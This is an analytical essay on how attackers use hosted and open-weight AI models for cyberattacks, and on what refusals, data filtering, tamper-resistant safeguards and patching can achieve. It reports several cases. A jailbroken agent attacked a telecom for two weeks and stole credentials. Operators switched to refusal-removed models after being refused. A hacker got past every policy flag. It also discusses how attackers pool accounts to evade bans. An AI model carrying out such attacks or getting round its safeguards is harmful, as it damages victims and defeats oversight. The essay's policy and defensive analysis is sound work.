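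*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organizations that used its data center and cloud. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, presumably a version of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. The attacker used a jailbreak prompt instead of a copy with refusals removed. Malbear Labs, which found the attacker's files, saw no refusals in more than 70 session transcripts.

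The human operator did little beyond setting the range of targets, putting three machines off-limits, asking about some of the findings and sending messages such as "Go on". When the victim's defenses blocked the agent, it changed its approach by itself.

The agent broke in, and the transcripts show it extracting dozens of sets of credentials. It also reported reaching what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Malbear doesn't say in the post whether anyone checked this with the victims, and an agent's report of its own success is weak evidence.

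Mascellino doesn't say whether the attacker ran the model privately or used DeepSeek's servers. If the attacker ran it privately, the case is strong evidence that a self-hosted agent can sustain a long attack with almost no supervision. If it ran on DeepSeek's servers, the company had two weeks to notice the attack and evidently didn't stop it.

*BOSSAI*, published in November by the research unit of the security company Acronis, describes one operator in Taiwan who ran twelve agents against hundreds of organizations in eleven countries. The operator wanted to use commercial models throughout. These models helped build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a flaw. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law.

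The operator then turned to abliterated models run locally. This is the only clear use of refusal-removed models in these four cases. The models were less effective than the commercial ones and short of computing resources. The agents were instructed not to bother the operator, so nobody corrected their mistakes. They hallucinated, produced more data than one person could handle, and skipped a Honduran military base as out of scope.

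Even so, Acronis confirmed that the attackers breached universities and emergency service providers and stole medical and personal data. The success rate is hard to estimate because the number of targets is given only as "hundreds" and the number of breaches isn't stated. It could be one in ten or one in a hundred.

The refusals in this case contrast with the telecom attack and Talos's logs, where models mostly complied. The difference is most likely due to the operators. Acronis describes an operator who gave no proof of permission when prompted for it, while the telecom attacker used a prepared jailbreak. Safeguards that stop only some operators are still useful, but how useful depends on how common those operators are.

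**exploit_agent.** Google said in November that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it believes is the first attack with no human involved at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that their system, which Google calls exploit_agent, combined several agents and used both frontier models and locally hosted ones, but it doesn't name the models. A configuration file prompted the user for API keys, the passwords that let a program use an online service, which fits with using models hosted online for part of the work.

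The hackers' server held victim data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto gives no number of successful break-ins, so this system's success can't be compared with BOSSAI's. It also isn't clear what the local models contributed. An attacker might use them for requests that a hosted model would refuse, or to save money on simple requests.

Google's claim of a "first" depends on a strict definition of an attack that AI ran on its own. Miessler counts 25 such attacks, so unless Google is wrong, he must accept some human involvement that Google does not.

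In December, Chen analyzed 6,360 files from an exposed server belonging to a Chinese-speaking group that Talos calls UAT-10147 (*Countering AI with AI*, 2026). The group used AI to support scanning and multi-stage intrusion attempts, but Chen's summary doesn't name a model. Talos judged that 209 of the files, about 3%, showed strong signs of AI authorship. Many of the others were inconclusive, so the share written by AI may be higher.

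The target lists and scans covered more than 650,000 systems, but there was limited evidence that the group got into many of them. Chen presents the operation partly as an example of what AI-assisted attacks can't yet do. The case shows why these attacks shouldn't be judged by their number of targets, since AI makes it easy to try a very large number of systems and most attempts fail.

### Sorting the cases by access

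Attackers used hosted models in two other recent cases. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) describes an espionage campaign in which Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and the hackers breached several organizations. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) describes the theft of 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data with help from Claude and sometimes ChatGPT.

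Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who chose DeepSeek as the model for an autonomous agent. The hacker accessed the model through DeepSeek's own API and had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. The agent compromised nothing in its autonomous runs, but the hacker stole data from three organizations through manual attacks.

The same hacker tested American tools but made little use of them. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that these controls helped push the hacker toward DeepSeek. This is plausible, but price or familiarity could also explain the choice.

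A group that Google calls UNC6508 and links to China ran an open-weight model inside its victims' cloud systems, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals*. This gave the group free computing power and avoided the trail that a commercial model would have left. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the group's targets included American medical facilities. Neither article says that the model's refusals had been removed.

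| How the attacker reached the model | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Hosted models only | The Claude Code espionage campaign; the Mexican data theft |
| Open-weight model through its developer's service | The hacker studied by Unit 42 |
| Open-weight model run by the attacker | UNC6508 |
| Hosted and local models together | exploit_agent |
| Hosted models, then refusal-removed local ones | BOSSAI |
| Unclear | The European telecom; UAT-10147 |

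These eight cases are not a random sample, since researchers publish what they find striking. But they show that attackers' options are more varied than a simple choice between hosted and local models. DeepSeek's own service gave the hacker Unit 42 described a capable model with few refusals, without the need to buy hardware or alter weights. For many attackers this may be the most attractive option, provided they accept that another company will hold records of their activity.

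Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek use is common among Chinese state-affiliated groups. The groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving AI mundane tasks and using it to develop malicious software. This comparison can't show how much of the increase came from DeepSeek, because the groups may also have had more orders to carry out.

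### Why attackers stay with hosted models

The most obvious reason for attackers to use hosted models is quality. The best hosted models are still much better than open-weight models at long jobs, and the gap is much larger for models that fit on a gaming computer. BOSSAI's operator became less effective after switching to a local model, and would presumably have stayed with the commercial models if they hadn't refused the operator's requests.

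Attackers also put money and effort into keeping their access. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* describes automated account registration and services that pool accounts so that bans matter less. Nobody would need these if a free download did the job equally well. (They also show that bans are a nuisance to attackers but not always a barrier.)

Some products that criminals sell as independent models depend on hosted ones. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service, claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A criminal who buys an "uncensored" model may unknowingly be using a hosted one, and will lose the service if the provider catches the seller.

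Running a large model locally also takes hardware that is expensive to buy or rent for occasional use. A hosted model costs nothing when idle, and it costs nothing at all for an attacker who steals someone else's access, as happened in three of the early entries in Miessler's dataset. UNC6508 has shown that attackers can also take over hardware for a local model, but they first have to break into a system that has enough of it.

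In AISI's network test, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost far less per run than Anthropic's models, so price alone doesn't clearly favor the leading hosted models. An attacker who wanted to save money would rent V4-Pro from DeepSeek rather than run it locally.

### Why attackers leave

BOSSAI's operator turned to local models because of refusals, and a refusal also prompted the switch that Talos saw in its logs. Bans are another reason to use local models, and they matter more for agents than for single questions because an agent's job can last for weeks. If a provider had a 10% chance each day (an invented figure) of noticing an attack and closing the account, a one-day job would finish 90% of the time, but a two-week job like the telecom attack would finish only 23% of the time. Attackers can reduce this risk by pooling accounts, or remove it by hosting the model themselves. As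 agents take on longer jobs, attackers will have more reason to run their own models.

Careful attackers may worry most about logs, because a provider that bans someone also keeps a record of what that person asked for. A state agency would rather not leave detailed evidence of its activity with an American company. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and had enough detail to sort their activity into 482 kinds of technique.

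An attacker who no longer needs the best model has little reason to accept these risks. An article in Lawfare argues that routine hacking no longer requires the best model. It describes an attacker who gave vague instructions to two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and let them fill in the gaps, and it says Qwen 3.6, running locally, could now easily do the same.

The argument is convincing for the largest open-weight models, since AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as the newer Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. It is less convincing for the version of Qwen 3.6 that fits on a gaming card. Even the later Qwen3.8-27B did poorly on hard command-line tasks, and the BOSSAI operator's experience suggests that "easily" is too strong. But many victims have weak defenses, and an attacker doesn't need a very good agent to break into their systems.

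Transmit Security, which sells fraud prevention, expects criminals to use different models for different parts of a job instead of switching entirely to open models. BOSSAI and exploit_agent both fit this prediction. Mixing models also makes sense for attackers, because they can send harmless-looking work to the best hosted model and run the rest locally.

### What the record misses

When attackers use a hosted model, records stay with a company that has staff looking for abuse and often publishes what they find, while local use leaves records only on the attacker's machine. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models and that the most capable attackers may choose others to avoid being seen. Google's reports are skewed in a similar way. Its September findings,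 as described by Cybersecurity Dive, cover groups that used Gemini, Claude and Codex, but Google can see use of Gemini far better than use of the other two.

The bias also affects Miessler's grades. A provider's own records count as confirmation, but investigators of a local attack may have only the style of the code as evidence. Unless they recover the attacker's files, the case can be graded "strong" at best. Looking only at confirmed cases will therefore probably make the bias worse.

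A little arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Let *q* be the share of local models among attacks where investigators identify the model, and suppose that they are *k* times as likely to identify a hosted model as a local one. The true odds that an attack used a local model are then

*k* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 10% and investigators identify both kinds equally well, the true share is also 10%. If they identify hosted models three times as often, the true share is 25%, and if ten times as often, 53%. Nobody knows this ratio, *k*, so the reports are consistent with local models being either rare or the majority.

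One way around the problem is to look at attacks that investigators reconstructed from the attacker's own files rather than a provider's records. The telecom attack, BOSSAI, exploit_agent and Unit 42's case all seem to fit this description, and all four involved an open-weight or locally hosted model. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and researchers may have publicized them partly because the models were unusual. Still, they suggest that lists based on providers' reports understate how far attackers have already moved to such models.

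This evidence has its own bias, because it comes from attackers who made mistakes. Malbear found the telecom attacker's files in an open directory, Talos found UAT-10147's on an exposed server, and the DeepSeek agent in Unit 42's case accidentally published its owner's whole workspace. Careful attackers who use local models would appear in neither kind of evidence. They are probably also more skilled, so BOSSAI's disappointing results may understate what a competent operator could get from the same models.

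## Do unrestricted agents cancel the value of company restrictions?

Nobody knows how many attackers already run their own models. Some critics of company restrictions think the number hardly matters, because an attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away today could start running one tomorrow. Their argument has three steps:

1. A free substitute for the hosted model exists.
2. People whom the company refuses can switch to it.
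3. Therefore, refusing them prevents nothing.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, comes close to arguing that unrestricted agents cancel the value of company restrictions. He calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

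The existence of unrestricted agents doesn't by itself show that company restrictions have no value, because a substitute can be worse than the original and people who are able to switch may not do so. The answer depends on how much worse the substitute is and how many people switch.

### Successes prevented

Suppose a company refuses *N* people who each want to carry out an attack. Let *h* be the chance that one of them would have succeeded with the hosted agent, *l* the chance with a local agent, and *s* the share who switch to one. If the rest give up, then

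successes prevented = *N* × (*h* − *s* × *l*).

With invented numbers, say the company refuses 100 people, and half of them would have succeeded with its model (*h* = 0.5).

| Share who switch | Weak local agent (*l* = 0.1) | Strong local agent (*l* = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46 prevented | 32 prevented |
| Everyone | 40 prevented | 5 prevented |

Refusals prevent nothing only if everyone switches to a local agent that is as good as the hosted one. Still, preventing five out of a possible 50 is little enough to worry anyone who relies on refusals.

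Better local agents will probably lead more people to switch. If the improvement in quality from 0.1 to 0.45 also raised the share who switch from 40% to 80%, the number prevented would fall from 46 to 14. People who don't switch may also use older methods instead. If they succeed 10% of the time, the 32 in the table becomes 26.

### How good the substitute is

The value of *l* depends on the task. GLM-5.3 builds exploits almost as well as the Mythos model that Anthropic withheld in April, but open-weight models have done much worse on long attacks.

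The value of company restrictions also depends on how many times an attacker is willing to try. Suppose a hosted agent completes an attack in 60% of attempts and a local one in 10%, roughly what AISI found on its simulated company network for the best hosted models and Kimi K3, respectively. Losing the hosted agent lowers the attacker's chance of success by 50 percentage points if they make one attempt, but by only 12 points if they make twenty independent attempts, because the local agent would then succeed at least once 88% of the time.

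A company that notices the early failures won't allow twenty attempts, so refusals protect well-monitored targets better than neglected ones.

### Who switches

Police regularly take down tools that criminals rent from one another, and the results are useful evidence about whether criminals switch to other tools. Uren describes the results of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against these services. Police disrupted one, Bumblebee, in May 2024, and it was back by October. Two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. Some criminals moved to a rival service, Rhadamanthys, until police took that down too in November 2025.

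So criminals do switch tools, but the security company Proofpoint, which Uren cites, found that takedowns forced them to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks and made them trust one another less. Uren compares takedowns to mowing a lawn, which has to be done repeatedly. He considers them worthwhile anyway, which seems a little inconsistent with his claim that restricting AI models is unwinnable.

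However, nobody can seize every copy of GLM-5.3, whereas police can seize a criminal's server a second time. Changing models may also take less work than changing malware suppliers.

Switching also takes skill. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits seen in real attacks weren't very good, and that attackers weren't yet skilled enough at using AI on a large scale to achieve their ambitions. Running a large model on a private server takes even more skill.

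Some attackers never need to switch to open-weight models. The hacker in Uren's main example broke into at least 14 companies using two hosted models. They flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past all ten. Because open-weight models played no part, the case is better evidence that refusals are unreliable than that substitutes make them pointless.

### What the formula leaves out

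The formula counts an attack delayed by six months as one that the refusal didn't prevent. In the worst case in the table, 45 people still succeed. If they have to wait half a year for a good enough open-weight model, and a third of their targets fix the relevant flaws in the meantime, then 15 of the 45 fail too, and the refusals have prevented 20 successes instead of 5.

It also treats a success with a hosted agent as being as bad as a success with a local one, although the hosted agent leaves records with a company that can close the account, warn the victims and tell other defenders what to look for. If an attacker moves to a local model after a refusal, the company no longer gets these records. Refusals can therefore make monitoring less effective, and a company may sometimes learn more by watching a suspicious user than by driving them away.

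Restrictions are more valuable than the formula implies because they also deter people from asking for help. *N* includes only people who asked and didn't get it, so it leaves out anyone who never asked because the provider keeps logs.

Counting successful attacks gives the same weight to an attack on a dentist's office as to one on an electricity grid. The best hosted models have their clearest advantage on long, difficult attacks, so the few attacks that refusals still keep from succeeding may include some of the most harmful.

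Finally, the calculation omits harm to legitimate users, such as the defenders at Hugging Face whose requests a hosted model blocked. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a more extreme case. In June, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable. Export controls followed, and Anthropic found them so complicated to comply with that it withdrew both Fable and Mythos entirely. If a restriction prevents only five attacks, blocking a few defenders can cancel the benefit.

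### Buying time

AISI and Anthropic both expect attackers to get a free substitute eventually, and they defend restrictions as a way to delay attackers until then. AISI says the delay gives defenders who can use the best hosted models time to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for the same reason. On this view, restrictions are useful in the months before the substitute arrives, even though the substitution argument is right about the long run.

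A May article in Lawfare argued that limiting a model to an approved group for 90 days would probably achieve less than people hoped. It suggested that the government first find out how many flaws each new model uncovers, how serious they are and whether vendors are fixing them. These are the right questions, because how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. During the Mythos head start, defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them.

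In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander takes a neutral position on open-weight models and, drawing a different lesson from the lag, advises people who worry about AI not to spend their political influence on banning them now. He thinks the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first small one, so he expects governments to step in long before AI-assisted hacking brings down the internet.

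Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a minor attack would probably trigger a ban before a catastrophic one became possible. He concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so a minor attack might not happen first.

A ban after the first disaster would stop the next open-weight release but couldn't recall the model that caused the disaster. Waiting for a warning makes more sense for hosted models, which a company can still withdraw.

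### Private use as the larger danger

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that policymakers have been worrying about the wrong model. Attackers who used a hosted model left logs that could later expose their methods and targets, and Saxe thinks this risk held them back. Once GLM-5.2 came out, they could run a capable agent privately on eight data-center chips in a warehouse, and he expected an underground market in renting such agents to other criminals.

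If Saxe is right that attackers will accept a somewhat worse model in exchange for secrecy, nearly all of them could switch to local agents while those agents are still clearly inferior. The evidence only partly supports him, because many attackers kept using Claude and ChatGPT even though those services keep logs. He also repeated reports that GLM-5.2 was about as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI later found it well behind both at hacking. His warning was probably more early than wrong, since GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap in exploit building two months later.

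Saxe wants companies to give defenders, and the vendors who build their tools, wide access to the best hosted models rather than restrict those models more, even if some attackers get access too. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he adds that strict rules and filters hold back startups and independent researchers who might invent better defenses.

His remedy would make attackers more likely to succeed with hosted models, in the hope that defenders gain more. That is a reasonable risk for organizations with security staff who can use the extra help. A small clinic with no such staff would face better-equipped attackers and gain only the benefits its suppliers passed on.

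### Open models as a defense and a check on power

On July 24, 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted an open letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By August, the letter had more than a hundred supporters, including OpenAI, Amazon and Hugging Face, according to Alexander.

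According to the letter, relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because they can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, sometimes without outsiders noticing. A Chinese news report, *硅谷推翻“闭源安全叙事”，2.8万亿参数中国大模型重构AI开放秩序* (吕, 2026), links this to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, cites the same incident in his case for open models.

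Open-weight models are only partly like Linux, the open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and fixes. Supporters often make this comparison, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports. Outsiders can find weaknesses in an open-weight model, but a fix reaches only people who install it. Someone who sought out a copy without refusals is unlikely to install an update that restores them.

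The argument about power is stronger, and it doesn't depend on open models being safe. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Huang warned restrictions could concentrate power in a few closed providers. 吕 reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg went further and called it dangerous to believe that only extreme centralization can make AI safe. A person can accept that open models will lead to some extra crime and still prefer them to letting a handful of companies decide who may use the technology.

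Both sides have money at stake. Cheaper models could leave customers with more to spend on Nvidia's hardware, while open-weight models undercut the prices of companies that sell access. According to a July article in Lawfare, an unnamed source close to the Trump administration claimed that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban every few months.

The labs are more careful in public. Anthropic said it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, which Alexander found ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI had backed the letter by the end of that month.

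### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, has publicly changed his position more than most people in this dispute. In April, he attacked the alarm over open weights in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects. But he admitted that an open model as good as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, because insecure computer systems were a present danger rather than a more hypothetical one.

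By early October he was more confident. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed, so he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had been released with open weights in April. He expected more attacks, but saw them as an acceleration of an existing problem.

A rush of serious software flaws followed, including some in PHP, and some people called it "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He still thought some predictions had been exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". But he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software, and he gave more credit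 to people who had predicted a period of instability.

Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to put the site online and get people to visit.

The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence for his claim about April, because defenders had already gotten their head start with Mythos Preview by then.

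Black October is also weak evidence against Lambert. Disclosing a flaw gives its owner the chance to fix it, so a surge in disclosures may be a sign of better defense. A large increase in damage by attackers using open-weight models would count against him, but neither episode establishes one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals prevent less as open models improve, society needs measures that still work when the user owns the model. One is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing refusals exposes less of it. This lowers *l* for the tasks that depend on the missing knowledge.

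The best evidence comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a keyword search to find documents that might deal with hazardous biology. For the strictest version, they removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main dataset. For a milder version, they used a second program on part of the data to identify and keep harmless documents that the search had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

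The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge but did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training.

That is a strong result, but the filtered models could still use the relevant information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it with a question, as a search tool might.

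An agent might still work more slowly on a subject its model knows little about. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices because they know what to look for, and that nobody seems to have tested whether this is true of large models. They also point out that 300 million tokens may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Retraining a model can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the protection may depend on how hard it is to collect suitable text.

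It is also unclear whether the method would work for hacking. A model can be useful without knowing much about dangerous viruses, but to program well, it has to know how programs fail. Casper and colleagues leave open whether developers can remove a model's attack skills without also removing its defensive ones. The models in the experiment were also tiny by current standards, about one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3.

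### Safeguards that resist alteration

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards hard to remove. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues found that this complemented data filtering because it made models worse at using dangerous information included in a prompt. But none of the defenses they tested, alone or combined, withstood the strongest attacks.

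Developers of these methods often report that a model can withstand thousands of examples of hostile retraining. When other researchers test such safeguards, the best last several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In October, Newsroom America reported on a new preprint that found there was still no approach that withstands every kind of tampering.

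CAISI states that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Casper and colleagues aim only to make harmful changes difficult enough to matter. This might stop a lone amateur, but amateurs usually download a copy that somebody else has altered. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable team willing to publish an altered copy.

A somewhat resistant safeguard could still delay altered copies by a few weeks after each release.

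### Testing altered copies before release

A developer who can't prevent people from altering a model can still test what an altered copy would do. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars, so cost is not a good reason to skip this testing.

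Under a proposal from counter-terrorism work, every developer of a leading open-weight model would try to remove the model's safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards were easy to remove and the model was highly capable, the developer would limit or cancel the release.

Nearly all current safeguards can be removed, so testing whether they hold has a predictable result. Measuring what the altered copy can do is more useful, but the result can change. Someone may later find a better harness or improve the model with further training, and the developer can't take back a release that looked safe at the time. Casper and colleagues also warn that because there are no standard procedures, developers can choose tests their models will pass.

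The results of checks on a model also have to affect the decision to release it. The US government's voluntary checks don't cover open-source models, and the government can't make a Chinese company delay a release.

Many experts favor releasing a model in stages, widening access as evidence of its safety accumulates, Newsroom America reports. Z.ai did a short version of this by testing with selected partners for two weeks. Casper and colleagues describe a possible middle stage in which users run most of the model while the developer keeps the rest on its own servers, so the developer could still cut off a user. But the two parts must exchange data for every token, which makes the model slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the developer's part if it is small.

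### Duties on hosting companies

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home. They depend on websites that distribute the files and on companies that rent out servers or sell access to a model already running. Legal duties on these businesses would make switching harder, which would lower *s*.

The duty for distributors might be to remove models made for attacks. Hugging Face already has such a rule, but publishers can evade it by renaming a model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer from a model's weights alone which original model it came from, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A platform could use these methods to recognize a banned model under a new name, but not to determine what a newly altered model was for.

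Companies that run altered models for paying customers are better placed to act because they know who is paying and can see unusual use. The same counter-terrorism proposal would require them to make reasonable checks on customers who use such models at scale. This seems the most practical of the duties because it resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI already do and would apply to perhaps dozens of businesses instead of millions of downloads.

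Providers could avoid such rules by moving to a country without them, and the underground market that Saxe predicts would ignore them everywhere. The police operations that Uren describes suggest that criminals would still lose time and trust, provided the police kept running them.

Firms that only rent out servers are a harder case. They might have to inspect what customers run to detect misuse, and privacy is one of the main reasons hospitals and security teams host their own models. Requiring these firms to verify the identity of anyone who rents a very large server would be less intrusive, but it would reveal little about what that person does with the server.

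### Faster patching

Fixing software works against every attacker, whichever model they use. In the worst case in the table, 45 of the 100 people still succeed after the company has refused them all. If better-maintained software halved their chance of success, 22 or 23 of those attacks would fail, compared with the 5 that the refusals prevented.

Uren therefore wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and more into securing their own and private systems. Much of that security work doesn't require advanced AI. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (April 2026) expected attackers to make more use of known flaws that organizations hadn't fixed. The best evidence that AI can speed up security work is still Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview on Firefox.

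However, few software projects have a staff like Mozilla's. Lambert cites a report that the people who respond to attacks were under strain by October. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits have started Patch the Planet, a program to help open-source projects, but someone still has to install each fix.

Protection against hacking depends mostly on patching software. The human body can't be patched that way, so protection against biological attacks depends more on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models, and biology is where filtering has worked best. Neither approach does much about fraud. Saxe expects altered models to keep up long, convincing relationships with victims of romance and investment scams, which requires no dangerous knowledge or software flaw.
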